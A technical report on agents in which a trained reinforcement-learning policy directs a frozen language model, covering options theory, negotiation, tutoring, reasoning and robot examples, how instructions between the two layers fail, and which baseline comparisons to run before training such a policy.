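# When a trained policy directs a language model: how the instructions between the two layers fail

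## How the two layers divide the work

Some artificial agents split their decisions between two models. The upper model, the high-level policy, uses the state of a task to pick the next step from a set of abstract actions, such as "ask a question" or "propose a counter-price". It passes this choice to the lower model, the executor, as an instruction, which is a piece of text, often a single sentence. The executor is a language model that turns the chosen step into words or concrete actions. Developers train the high-level policy on the results of many attempts at the task, usually by reinforcement learning. They usually keep the executor frozen, meaning its weights do not change.

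*Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey of how developers adapt agents after initial training, reports a shift in 2025 in the components that developers train for frozen models. Earlier work mostly trained passive tools, such as document retrievers. Newer work trains components that plan for the frozen model, steer it or set its computing budget.

An agent built this way can fail even when each layer does its job well. The policy may pick a sensible action and the language model may write a sensible sentence, but the sentence may not do what that action did in the policy's training. The theory that these agents borrow helps explain how this happens.

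### States, actions and options

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number called the reward. A policy gives the probability of taking each available action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of future rewards, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

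In a basic MDP every action lasts one time step, which suits a move in a board game but not a trip to a distant city. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, added options, which are courses of action that run for a variable time. An option has three parts:

- an initiation set, which contains the states where the agent may start the option;
- an inner policy, which picks the small actions while the option runs;
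- a termination condition, which gives the probability that the option stops in each state it reaches.

An option for opening a door, for example, is available only where there is a door. Its inner policy directs the agent to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends once the agent recognises that the door is open.

A policy over options sits above these inner policies. It picks an option and picks again only when that option stops. Since an option can run for any number of steps, the upper policy decides at irregular intervals, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) notes in restating the framework. A decision process with actions of varying length is called a semi-Markov decision process.

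Sutton and colleagues showed that an MDP with a fixed set of options, each run to its end, always forms a semi-Markov process. The proof relies on one condition: the next state, the reward collected on the way and the time taken must depend only on the option and the state in which it started. Where that holds, ordinary learning methods need little change. Suppose option o starts in state s and stops k steps later in state s′, having collected discounted reward r. Q-learning, a standard method, then updates its estimate of the option's value:

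Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γᵏ · max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

Here α sets the size of the update, and the maximum is taken over the options o′ available in s′. The inner policy does not appear in the update, because the learner goes directly from s to s′ and treats the option as an "indivisible, opaque unit".

Dividing the work this way makes planning more efficient. In a grid of four rooms, Sutton and colleagues gave a planner options for walking to each doorway. With the goal in a doorway, two rounds of planning were enough to value every state accurately. After the same two rounds, planning with single steps had reached only the cells within two steps of the goal. However, a plan is sure to achieve its computed value only if the agent's model of each option is correct.

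In classical hierarchies, a designer writes or trains the inner policy for each option. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which the lower layer receives its own reward for progress towards the current subgoal. A frozen language model has had no such training on the menu of options. Its behaviour comes from other training, and the sentence it is given has to select the right inner policy. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025), a robotics paper, uses notation that distinguishes the label "pick up spoon" from the option that carries it out, which has a start condition, a controller and a stopping rule.

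### One turn of a bargaining agent

*Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that haggles over second-hand goods. A small planner, trained by reinforcement learning against a simulated seller, directs a frozen language model that plays the buyer. The planner chooses from eleven negotiation strategies.

Suppose the item is a bicycle with a list price of 200 dollars, and the buyer's private target is 150. The planner reads the state, which is the dialogue so far, and picks the action "propose a counter price". A lookup table then supplies the matching sentence: "Please propose a new price or a new price range." Turning the abstract action into an instruction in this way is called rendering. The program places the sentence in the executor's prompt, along with the buyer's role, the item's name and description,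 the target price and a request for one short sentence in reply. The executor also gets the dialogue history, and might write "Would you take 170 dollars?" Another language model plays the seller and answers from the dialogue alone, without seeing the strategy instruction. With these two lines added to the dialogue, the planner picks again.

In the options framework, the inner policy is the language model conditioned on that one sentence. The stopping rule is trivial because each abstract action ends with the buyer's reply, so it lasts exactly one turn, although the executor produces many words in that turn.

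The instruction does not specify a price, so offers of 155 and 185 dollars would both comply fully, as would "somewhere between 150 and 180". Deng and colleagues suggest this as a reason why ChatGPT compromised more readily than two open models in the buyer's role. Yet the agent's main job is to get a good price. They score a deal by the share of the gap between the seller's price and the buyer's target that the buyer wins. For the bicycle, a deal at 155 dollars scores 0.9 and a deal at 185 scores 0.3.

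### From the chosen action to the new state

The same turn can be written as a chain:

s → a → u → y → s′

The policy picks action a in state s. Rendering turns a into the instruction text u. The executor reads u together with its own context h, meaning everything else in its prompt and memory, and produces behaviour y. The environment responds, and the task moves to state s′. Each link may involve chance, so the probability of ending in s′ after choosing a in s is a sum over everything that can happen in between:

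P(s′ | s, a) = Σ R(u | a, s) · C(h | s) · E(y | u, h) · T(s′ | s, y)

The sum runs over all instructions u, contexts h and behaviours y. R is the rendering, which puts all its weight on one sentence when the template is fixed. C gives the executor's context when the task is in state s. E is the executor, and T is the world's response, assuming for simplicity that s contains everything that affects that response. If an action takes many steps, y stands for all the behaviour until a completion check lets the policy choose again, and the left side must also include the time taken.

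The policy controls only a. It learns from experience about the left side of the equation as a whole, meaning what tends to follow a in s. An action therefore means whatever the executor does with it. If the executor concedes ten dollars every time it is told to "propose a counter-price", the policy has in effect learned the value of conceding ten dollars, regardless of how the menu labels the action.

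Some recent systems build this dependence into their definitions. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to choose among four actions for a frozen tool-using model: ask the user, search, make a reversible change, or commit to an irreversible one. They define an action's value by what happens when that frozen model carries it out for one turn and then finishes the task alone: the chance of success, minus weighted terms for interaction cost and unauthorised irreversible steps. They gathered data with two executors of different sizes and compared actions only within the same executor. *E³-Orch* (2026), which trains a coordinator for other agents and tools, also treats its frozen executors as part of the environment. *Influencing LLM Multi-Agent Dialogue via Policy-Parameterized Prompts* (2026) makes the prompt itself the policy's action, so a and u are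 the same, but the result still depends on the model that reads the prompt.

The policy also learns an average value for each label, which can hide large differences between the utterances under it. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, separate the value of a strategy from the value of a particular utterance that expresses it. They call the problem action aliasing. In the symbols used here, it is measured by the variance of Q(s, a, y) with s and a fixed, averaged over the situations that arise. When this variance is zero, every utterance under a label has the same expected result, so the label describes the choice completely. As the variance rises, a policy that works with labels alone compares averages over utterances whose expected results differ more and more. A single failed negotiation also can't show whether the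 strategy or the wording was at fault. Ma and colleagues trained one model to both pick the strategy and write the utterance, so their system has no frozen executor. The definition still applies to a frozen executor, because it requires only a spread of behaviours under a single label.

### Where the chain fails

Each link has its own way of going wrong, and a change of executor disturbs the whole chain.

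*The action leaves too much open.* With a counter-price, for example, the policy chooses the type of move and the executor chooses the number, which may matter more. The amount of behaviour that one abstract action covers is called its granularity.

If a language model turns the policy's action into an instruction, it can word the same action differently on different turns, and the model that follows the instruction may respond differently to each wording. A fixed template removes that variation but doesn't guarantee that the model will interpret the instruction as the designer intended.

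*The executor's context lacks part of the state.* The policy may base its choice on information that the executor never receives. For customer-service dialogue, *Decoupling Strategy and Execution in Task-Focused Dialogue via Goal-Oriented Preference Optimization* (2026) gives its strategy layer the recent conversation history and focuses its reply-writing layer on the current turn. With a division like that, an instruction to return to the earlier offer could refer to a figure that the writing layer does not have. The executor can also have information that the policy lacks. Sutton and colleagues allow for options whose inner policies use a more detailed state than the upper policy does.

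The language model's behaviour may not follow the instruction. A buyer model, for example, might accept the seller's price when instructed to counter it. Adherence is the match between instruction and behaviour. The problem may not be limited to free-text instructions. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) reports a misalignment between planner and executor in robot systems where the plan takes forms such as a sequence of waypoints. Liu and colleagues reduce the risk by restricting the executor's options. When their controller picks a tool-based action, the program gives the executor only the tools in that category and requires it to call one.

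*It can be hard to tell when a behaviour is finished.* One-turn actions avoid this problem, but an instruction such as "find out what the seller paid for it" may take one question or five, or may never succeed. If the policy regains control too early, it interrupts useful work, and if it regains control too late, the executor continues with a step that no longer helps. In options theory, an upper policy that can check on work in progress compares the value of continuing with the value of choosing afresh at each step, and switches if the second is higher. This requires reliable value estimates for half-finished actions.

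*The executor changes.* A provider may update the model, or a developer may swap it for a cheaper one. E in the formula is then a different function, but the policy's estimates still describe the old one. The state that the policy reads may not show the change. The four-room example required the agent's model of each option to be correct, and here it no longer is.

The trained policy can fail to distinguish these faults because it receives all of them as a lower reward. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that tries to fetch a cup but closes its gripper without securing it. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may be out of date, the grasp may be unsuitable, or the movement may have come too late. Finding the cause takes evidence from each component, because the missed grasp shows only that the attempt failed.

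### Three kinds of system

Much of what researchers have measured about these faults comes from neighbouring designs, and how far a result transfers depends on which layer differs.

This report is mainly about systems in which a trained policy directs a language model. Examples include the bargaining agent and the controller in *Agents' Last Doubt*, although that controller is trained to fit recorded outcomes of alternative actions, not by reinforcement learning in the usual sense. In a third example, *RPS* (2026), a small neural network picks a prompt from a pool in each of ten rounds of dialogue, for instance while a language model plays a lawyer questioning a suspect. Results from such systems bear directly on the handoff, which is everything that passes between the layers. However, in all three, each abstract action lasts a single turn and the training data come from simulated interaction.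 The results can show how much it matters how the executor interprets an instruction, but they reveal little about subtasks that run for many steps or about reports that come back from the executor.

An orchestrator is an upper-layer language model that directs other language models by writing subtasks in free text. These subtasks are often long. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) divides the orchestrator's work into five decisions: when to create a sub-agent, whom to give the work to, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. As of May 2026, Zhang had found no explicit reinforcement-learning method for deciding when to stop. *HiPER* (2026) applies the options framework to language-model agents, with subgoals as options and each turn's actions in the layer below. *AOrchestra* (2026) writes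 each delegation as four parameters, which include the instruction, the context and the tools.

The executors in these systems are language models, so evidence about missing context or disobeyed instructions transfers well. Evidence about the upper layer transfers less well because an orchestrator can rephrase or explain a request that the executor misunderstood, while a policy with a fixed menu can only pick the same item again or a different one. An orchestrator that works from a prompt alone also has no learned action values that could become outdated when the executor changes. Public information does not always show whether an orchestrator was trained. Zhang identifies Moonshot's Kimi as the clearest public case of a trained orchestrator, while the public material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code does not show whether training targeted coordination.

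The most controlled comparisons come from robotics, where an upper model that handles images and text writes short commands for a vision-language-action model (VLA). A VLA is a robot policy that takes camera images and a text instruction and outputs movements. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) gives the example of "make me a sandwich", which the upper model breaks into commands such as "open the bread bag". *τ₀-VLA* (2026) divides the work in the usual way, with the upper policy determining which subtask is appropriate and the lower policy determining how to execute it.

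Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, described such systems as an options-style loop and varied one component at a time. Changing the executor had a large effect, while the size of the upper model made little difference. Of the stopping rules they compared, the worst had the upper model predict in advance how long a command would take. Experiments like these can isolate the effect of a stopping rule or an executor, which the dialogue studies mostly have not done, and researchers can check the results against the true position of every object in a simulator.

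The comparison with robots is weakest at the executor. A VLA learns mostly from short demonstrations, and Hu and colleagues attribute one fine-tuned model's poor performance to a likely loss of instruction following, including when instructions are slightly reworded. A general-purpose language model has trained on far more varied text, so robot results probably make it look more sensitive to wording than it is. They may also make its work look easier to check than it is, because a simulator can detect whether a mug is on a plate, but there is no equivalent test for whether a reply reassured someone.

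## Deciding whether to put a trained policy above the language model

A language model can haggle, tutor or work through a maths problem with no policy above it, and using it alone avoids the faults that arise when a policy passes it instructions. A trained policy is therefore worth adding only if it improves results enough to outweigh those faults. The size of that improvement depends a great deal on how good the language model already is.

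### What the split can buy

The main reason to put a trained policy above a language model is to optimise for long-term results. Developers train language models to follow the user's lead, so a model acting as a buyer negotiates poorly when the user is the seller. Reinforcement learning can credit an early move, such as a low first offer, for a result many turns later. Applying it to the language model itself means changing billions of weights, which the developer usually can't do if the model is available only through a provider's API. A small separate policy can learn from the same rewards while the language model stays unchanged.

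A menu also shrinks the space the learner has to explore. Choosing one of eleven strategies on each of eight turns allows about 214 million sequences, while a single reply of twenty tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, has roughly 10⁹⁴ possible forms. When the reward comes only at the end of a conversation, the learner has to divide the credit among eight choices instead of several hundred tokens.

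Finally, a developer can inspect and restrict the policy's choices. A log of abstract actions shows, for example, that the agent made a counter-offer on turn three, and a line of code can forbid that move in certain states. The log omits whatever the executor decides, such as the price.

The idea is older than today's language models. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018), by He He, Derek Chen and colleagues, separated negotiation strategy from wording. Its dataset of bargaining dialogues, CraigslistBargain, became a common test for later planners, including the haggling agent described above.

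### PPDPP: a trained planner above GPT-3.5

Deng and colleagues called that agent's planner PPDPP. They also built versions for emotional support, with eight strategies, and for teaching English-to-Italian translation, with five. These worked the same way as the bargaining planner. All three planners were copies of RoBERTa, a small pre-trained language model, and the executor was GPT-3.5.

The planner first learned by imitation from human dialogues, predicting the strategy label that annotators had given to each turn. It then trained by reinforcement learning on 1,000 simulated conversations, in which GPT-3.5 played both the agent and the seller, patient or student. After each exchange, GPT-3.5 also answered a multiple-choice question about how close the conversation was to its goal. The program converted ten sampled answers to numbers and averaged them. If the average reached a threshold,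 the conversation ended in success and the average became the final reward. Otherwise the planner received a small penalty, such as −0.1, and the conversation continued for up to eight turns.

At the end, a policy-gradient step adjusted the planner's weights θ for each turn t:

θ ← θ + α · Rₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

α is the step size and Rₜ is the discounted reward from turn t to the end. The step makes strategy aₜ more likely in state sₜ when Rₜ is positive and less likely when negative.

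| System | Emotional support: success | Tutoring: success | Bargaining: deals closed | Bargaining: sale-to-list ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 0.7692 | 0.6903 | 0.3830 | 0.1588 |
| Planner, imitation only | 0.7308 | 0.7965 | 0.6649 | 0.2280 |
| Planner, imitation then reinforcement learning | 0.8462 | 0.8407 | 0.6117 | 0.3376 |

The test sets were small. In emotional support, the full planner succeeded in 110 of 130 conversations and plain prompting in 100. If the two are treated as independent samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about ten percentage points either way, which is larger than the difference itself. The best of the other prompting methods, in which a language model gives feedback on practice conversations, succeeded in 105 but used about six times as many tokens. The tutoring result is firmer, with the planner succeeding in 95 of 113 conversations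 and plain prompting in 78.

In emotional support, a planner trained only by imitation did worse than plain prompting. A planner trained only by reinforcement learning did almost as well on every task as one trained with both methods, so most of the benefit came from learning from outcomes.

In bargaining, reinforcement learning got the buyer better prices but closed fewer deals. The sale-to-list ratio is the deal score from the bicycle example, with zero for a failed negotiation. Dividing the ratio by the share of deals closed gives the average for completed deals, which rose from about 0.34 to 0.55. For the bicycle, that means paying about 172 dollars instead of about 183. The number of deals fell from 125 to 115 out of 188. Deng and colleagues expected this, because a buyer who pushes harder makes the seller less willing to agree. Whether the result is an improvement depends on how badly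 the buyer needs a bicycle, and the reward has to reflect that need.

### How far to trust simulated users

In these tests the user and the judge were both language models. Deng and colleagues checked each on 50 dialogues per task. The judge's labels matched human labels with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) above 0.93 on all three tasks. In multi-turn conversations, annotators rated the simulated users as at least as natural as the people in the original dialogues. But neither check tested whether simulated users react to tactics as real people would. A simulated seller can write natural sentences and still give way to a tactic that would annoy a real seller.

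Human annotators also compared PPDPP's replies with those of three other prompting methods, not including plain prompting, and mostly preferred PPDPP. The annotators judged finished text, so the comparison doesn't show whether a distressed person would have felt better.

Better evidence from real people comes from a similar design. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in a five-month Python course at ten Taipei high schools. All the students had the same chatbot tutor. For a random half, a planner chose the difficulty of each practice problem. It estimated what each student knew from a language model's reading of the student's chats and code edits. The other students worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. Among the 770 students analysed, those with the planner scored 0.15 standard deviations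 higher on a written exam taken without AI.

The trial supports giving long-range decisions to a separate planner. It doesn't test the handoff, because the planner chose problems for the student and gave no instructions to the chatbot. It also leaves open whether a language model, simply asked to pick the next problem, would have done as well.

### A small navigator for reasoning

Hao, Li and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for reasoning tasks in *RL of Thoughts*. Their upper layer, the navigator, is a neural network with 2,566 parameters that chooses among five blocks: reason one step, decompose the problem, debate several plans, refine the last step, or give the final answer. Each block has its own prompt for the frozen language model. After each block, the language model scores its own work on seven points, such as whether the calculation is correct, and these scores form the navigator's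 state. During training, a separate reward model grades every intermediate step, so the navigator gets feedback before the final answer.

Hao and colleagues trained the navigator on competition maths and then compared it with other ways of choosing blocks. The executor was Qwen2.5-7B, and the tests covered school maths, graduate-level science and general knowledge. Average accuracy was:

- 63.89% when the model answered directly;
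- 65.22% with a fixed sequence of decompose, reason and refine;
- 65.66% with a navigator trained by supervised learning on 20,000 random choices and their scores;
- 67.16% with a language model prompted to choose the blocks;
- 72.18% with the navigator trained by reinforcement learning.

The five-point lead over the prompted navigator is the most useful figure here. Both navigators had the same blocks and the same executor, so the lead shows that training can add something that prompting does not. The supervised navigator, which did poorly, was trained on data from random choices, whereas reinforcement learning collects more data on the sequences that turn out to work.

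The navigator compares less favourably with direct answering once token use is counted. It used 2,367 tokens per question on average, against 415 for a direct answer. A much simpler way to use extra tokens is to sample four chains of reasoning and take a majority vote. Based on the scores that Hao and colleagues report, voting averages 69.8% on the same three tests, and its gain over direct answering is about 70% as large as the navigator's. Voting used more tokens than the navigator, partly because its prompts included worked examples. Nearly all of the navigator's remaining advantage came from the science questions, where it scored 44.64% against 38.84% for voting. On school maths the two were less than a point apart.

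A policy with bad information can be worse than no policy. When Hao and colleagues replaced the navigator's state with random values, average accuracy fell to 61.13%, lower than with direct answering. The drop also shows that the navigator uses its state.

### What changes with a stronger executor

GPT-3.5 needed a lot of help, so a planner could improve its performance substantially. Later dialogue results suggest that better executors achieve much of that improvement without a planner.

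*DialogXpert* (Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues, 2025) lets the frozen language model do part of the planning. The model reads the conversation and a running estimate of the user's emotions, then names the four most suitable strategies on the menu. A small network trained by Q-learning picks one. With Qwen2.5-14B as the language model and no reinforcement learning, the system succeeded in 94% of emotional-support cases, 93% of tutoring cases and 88% of negotiations. PPDPP's fully trained planner had reached 85%, 84% and 61%. Reinforcement learning raised DialogXpert's rates to between 97% and almost 100%. It again helped most clearly with the negotiated price, raising the sale-to-list ratio from 0.2952 to 0.4389.

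The comparison between the two systems is seriously confounded. Rakib and colleagues used one language model as agent, user and judge, so changing the executor also changed the simulated seller and the standard of success. Their table lists PPDPP under a different model, Vicuna-13B, but gives the scores that Deng and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5. Comparing results with and without reinforcement learning on the same model is a fairer test of the policy. Even that doesn't cleanly measure what the network learned, because in the reported setting the agent explores half the time instead of taking the network's first choice.

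Human annotators saw a smaller difference. When both planners directed Vicuna-13B in 20 tutoring exchanges, the annotators preferred DialogXpert in 40% of comparisons and PPDPP in 38%. In emotional support, they preferred DialogXpert in 51% and PPDPP in 41%.

Search is another alternative to a trained policy. In *Planning Like Human*, He, Liao and colleagues (2024) object that PPDPP picks a strategy from the dialogue so far without considering how the user might react. When the policy's two most probable strategies have similar probabilities, their system runs a tree search, in which language models simulate possible continuations before the agent chooses a strategy. In the figures that Rakib and colleagues reproduce, searching on every turn raised success in emotional support from 90% to 99%. In bargaining, it closed 97% of deals, compared with 74% for the policy alone, but with a worse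 sale-to-list ratio (0.2728 compared with 0.4108). Rakib and colleagues estimate that search takes about 30 model calls per action. Search also has an advantage in these tests that it would lose with real people, because it plans using a simulated user and is then tested on one.

### Advising Gemini and Claude

In *ADVISD*, Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to advise a frozen executor from 2026, either Gemini 3.7 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6, on tasks that involve calling tools. Before each of the executor's responses, the advisor either writes advice or abstains. The upper layer is trained, as in PPDPP, but it writes free text instead of choosing from a menu, which gives it far more ways to confuse the executor.

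The table gives scores on BFCL-v3, a tool-calling test from the same source as the training tasks, and on the telecom section of τ²-bench, a customer-service test the advisors weren't trained on.

| Upper layer | Gemini, BFCL-v3 | Claude, BFCL-v3 | Gemini, telecom | Claude, telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 54.9 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 56.1 | 54.2 | 83.3 | 86.0 |
| Second copy of the executor | 59.2 | 60.4 | 83.6 | 87.7 |
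| Qwen3-8B trained on task rewards | 61.4 | 58.9 | 90.4 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B trained with ADVISD | 67.8 | 63.1 | 92.4 | 93.3 |

So a trained upper layer can still help a recent model, by ten points in one case and eight in the other. With Gemini, the gain was largest when the task lacked a tool or information it needed, or when the context was long. The gain was only 2.5 points on the ordinary version of the same tasks. The executor could mostly do the work, and the advisor helped it notice what was missing.

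On the telecom tasks, both executors scored above 90 without advice, and advice mostly lowered their scores. A second copy of Gemini, prompted to advise but not trained for it, lowered the first copy's score by 7.9 points, even though the two were equally capable. Advice from the untrained Qwen3-8B lowered the score slightly more. Even the best advisor raised the score by less than a point, which is within the variation between runs.

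Ordinary reinforcement learning also gave mixed results. With Claude on BFCL-v3, the advisor trained on task rewards scored four points above the unaided executor but below a second copy of Claude that had no training as an advisor. A developer who compared the trained advisor only with the unaided executor would have missed the better option.

ADVISD adds a second source of learning. After an imperfect attempt, a reflection step proposes corrections to the advice, but some of these concern advice that the executor never needed. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of an executor that searches for flights reliably but sometimes guesses the passenger's identifier when booking. More detailed advice about searching would change nothing, yet learning to give it alters the advisor's weights and can weaken its advice about booking. ADVISD therefore estimates where advice matters. It takes the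 executor's recorded response y, with T tokens, and measures how much the advice changes the advisor's own prediction of it:

c = (1/T) · Σ [ log π(yₜ | context with advice) − log π(yₜ | context without advice) ]

Each prediction also uses the earlier tokens of the response. The method keeps a correction if the size of c exceeds a threshold or if the advisor abstained on that turn. It sets the threshold by scoring advice taken from unrelated tasks. With Gemini on BFCL-v3, keeping the same number of corrections at random gave 62.9 instead of 67.8, so most of the gain over ordinary reinforcement learning depended on choosing the right corrections.

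### Which comparisons to run first

These results suggest running the cheap comparisons before training anything, because each one can make the policy unnecessary.

1. **The executor alone, with a good prompt.** The prompt should state the goal and may list the strategies. When Deng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 choose a strategy for itself before each reply, it closed 56% of deals instead of 38%, but its success in tutoring fell from 69% to 53%. Automatic prompt optimisation is worth trying too. It added 1.6 points for Gemini and 3.1 for Claude on BFCL-v3, although the optimised prompts then did worse than no optimisation on every other benchmark that Agrawal and colleagues tried.

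2. **The executor alone, with the same budget.** If the two-layer agent will use five times as many tokens, the single model should have them as well, for repeated sampling with a vote or for search.

3. **A fixed sequence and a random choice from the menu.** Both keep the instructions but remove the decision. If either one matches the trained policy, the benefit comes from the instructions themselves, and a script will do.

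4. **A language model prompted to choose from the same menu.** This is the closest rival to a trained policy, and it needs no reward, simulator or training run. It should see the same state as the policy would.

5. **The trained policy, over several training runs.** Agrawal and colleagues trained each advisor three times and tested each version four times, which shows how much of a difference is chance. At least one test should use a simulated user and a judge that played no part in training, and real users should follow before anyone relies on the result.

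The case for a split is weak if the executor alone already scores close to the ceiling, as on the telecom tasks, or if the trained policy beats the prompted one by less than the spread between runs. It is also weak if the consequences of a choice appear immediately, because there is no delayed reward to trace back and a classifier trained on good choices may be enough. Finally, it is weak for tasks where the important decision is part of the action itself, such as the price in a counter-offer.

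The decision also depends on access to the executor's weights. Hao and colleagues compared their navigator, working with the frozen Llama-3.1-8B, with published results for models fine-tuned for maths. The navigator averaged 73.3% on two maths tests, and the better fine-tuned model averaged 77.4%. Fine-tuning takes more compute and has to be repeated for each new model, but it removes the handoff between policy and language model.

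If the comparisons do favour a trained policy, its menu should include an item that sends no instruction, so that the policy can learn where the executor does better alone. ADVISD's advisor had this option, and scores fell by 0.6 to 1.7 points when Agrawal and colleagues stopped training it on the turns where it had abstained. The developer can check the log to see how often the policy sends no instruction, and can remove the upper layer if this happens on nearly every turn.

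## Choosing actions of the right size

After deciding to train a policy, a developer has to list the actions it can choose from and decide how much each one covers. An action that is too broad leaves the important decision to the language model, which nobody trained on the results of that decision. Making actions too narrow gives the policy more choices to learn about and requires it to specify details it may be unable to see.

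### An instruction without a price

Suppose a seller lists an item at 100 dollars and the buyer's target is 60. Deng and colleagues' deal score gives the buyer 0.5 for a deal at 80 dollars and 0.125 for one at 95. The policy may have chosen "propose a counter price" both times, and the executor may have received the same instruction, without a price.

The policy learns only the average value of the executor's replies y:

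Q(s, a) = Σ P(y | s, a) · Q(s, a, y)

If the executor offers 80 half the time and 95 the other half, and the seller accepts both, the learned value is 0.3125, an average that neither deal earns. This average becomes a problem when sellers differ. Suppose a firm seller ends the negotiation if the buyer offers less than 95.

| What happens | Flexible seller | Firm seller |
|---|---|---|
| The executor offers 80 | 0.5 | 0 |
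| The executor offers 95 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| The policy picks "propose a counter price" | 0.3125 | 0.0625 |

If the dialogue so far shows whether the seller is flexible or firm, a policy that could specify the price would score 0.5 with the flexible seller and 0.125 with the firm one. The policy with the vaguer action can't reach those scores however long it trains, because none of its actions specifies either offer.

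The loss would disappear if the executor picked the right number by itself, but Deng and colleagues' results suggest that executors have their own tendencies in choosing it. They trained the planner with three different executors (GPT-3.5, Vicuna-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-Chat) and kept GPT-3.5 as the seller and the judge. GPT-3.5 closed more deals than the two open models, but on worse terms. The average scores understate the gap in terms, because a failed negotiation counts as zero and the open models failed more often.

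Deng and colleagues suggest that the missing price is the reason. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by putting a price in the instruction. The three models also differ in many other ways, and each worked with a planner trained alongside it.

The menu leaves the executor to choose the price and to decide whether to reveal the buyer's target, which is in the executor's prompt. In a sample dialogue about furniture listed at 150 dollars, GPT-3.5, without any strategy instructions, disclosed its budget of 135 dollars at the start and stuck to it, and the negotiation ended without a deal.

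One fix is to give the action a parameter. The 2018 system that first separated negotiation strategy from wording had actions such as "propose(price=50)", so the upper layer chose the price and the lower layer chose the words.

### What a finer menu demands

The drawback of finer actions is that the policy has less training data for each one. If a developer replaces "propose the first price" and "propose a counter price" with five price levels each, the menu grows from 11 items to 19. PPDPP's 1,000 training conversations contain at most 8,000 choices. If the policy tries every item equally often, that is about 730 choices per item with the old menu and 420 with the new one.

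A shortage of information can be harder to fix than a shortage of data. The bargaining planner reads only the dialogue, so it doesn't see the target price, which is in the executor's prompt. It can't tell whether an offer of 80 dollars is halfway to a target of 60 or already below a target of 85. If "offer 80 dollars" were added to its menu, the planner would have to choose whether to use it without knowing the target, which is the most important fact for that decision.

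The developer can give the planner the target, or make the action relative. An action such as "offer the midpoint between the seller's last price and your target" lets the policy decide how hard to push, and a line of code can calculate the figure and put it in the instruction. Three or four such actions would cover most of what a list of dollar amounts could do, and they would mean the same thing for a bicycle as for a sofa.

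### Letting the upper layer choose the level

The best action size may vary from state to state. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system whose upper layer chooses how detailed each command should be. The executor is a vision-language-action model (VLA). The upper layer is Gemini 3.0, which is prompted for this job and not trained for it with reinforcement learning.

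An ordinary VLA learns from one label per demonstration, such as "put the carrot in the pot". Chen and colleagues used other models to divide each demonstration into subtasks and restate every subtask in several styles. This turned about 38,000 labels into nearly two million commands, which included:

- subtasks, such as "reach for the carrot";
- motions, such as "move left" or "open gripper";
- points, which give the pixel position of an object to grasp;
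- traces, which give a series of pixel positions for the gripper to follow;
- combinations of these.

During training, the program picked one matching command at random for each frame, so a single executor learned all the styles. At run time, Gemini receives the camera images and its own earlier commands. It reasons about which style is likely to work, writes a command, and decides again after 20 steps.

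For comparison, Chen and colleagues gave Gemini the same history but allowed it to write only subtasks. The table shows average progress on ten multi-step tasks. Progress is the share of completed steps, such as picking up the right object, so these figures aren't rates of full success.

| Upper layer | All tasks | "Put the screw on the plate" |
|---|---|---|
| None (an ordinary VLA receives the whole task) | 48 | 60 |
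| Gemini, subtasks only | 64 | 30 |
| Gemini, several styles, no written reasoning | 78 | 70 |
| Gemini, several styles, with reasoning | 84 | 80 |

The 20-point gain from having a choice of styles is about three times its standard error, and progress improved on all ten tasks. Most of the gain remained when Gemini chose without reasoning first.

The screw task shows how subtask commands alone can fail. Gemini wrote "Grasp the screw", and the robot picked up a toy corn cob. Gemini detected the mistake, instructed the robot to release the corn, and wrote "Grasp the screw" again. Over four attempts, the robot picked up the corn twice and a mushroom twice. The robot's training data contained no object called a screw, so the name did not lead it to the right object. The robot could still grasp unfamiliar objects when a command gave their position, but Gemini could not give positions when limited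 to subtasks. With this limit, the robot did worse on the task than it did with no upper layer.

A policy with a fixed menu is likewise stuck when its executor misreads an item, unless the menu offers another way to express the same intention.

Chen and colleagues also put a person in the upper layer, with at least two seconds between commands. With every command style available, the person completed nearly all the tasks. When limited to one style, the person did best with motions overall, while points and traces worked best for unfamiliar objects. Subtasks were not the best style for any group of tasks, though they were reliable for reaching for familiar objects.

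Motions work surprisingly well as actions, given how little "move left" specifies. Chen and colleagues observed that the robot usually also moved down towards something it could pick up when its gripper was empty, or up towards a container when its gripper was full. The executor had learned what usually follows such a movement and used that to fill in the rest. This helps when there is one object on the left but causes errors when there are two. How much an action leaves open therefore depends on what the executor has learned as well as on the wording.

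The upper layer could not reliably give very fine commands. Chen and colleagues removed traces from Gemini's options because it was bad at drawing them. Gemini also missed some cases where changing the style of command would have helped. The robot sometimes put an object in the right place and then picked it up again when told to go on to the next step. A command to move away would have avoided this, but Gemini seldom gave that command.

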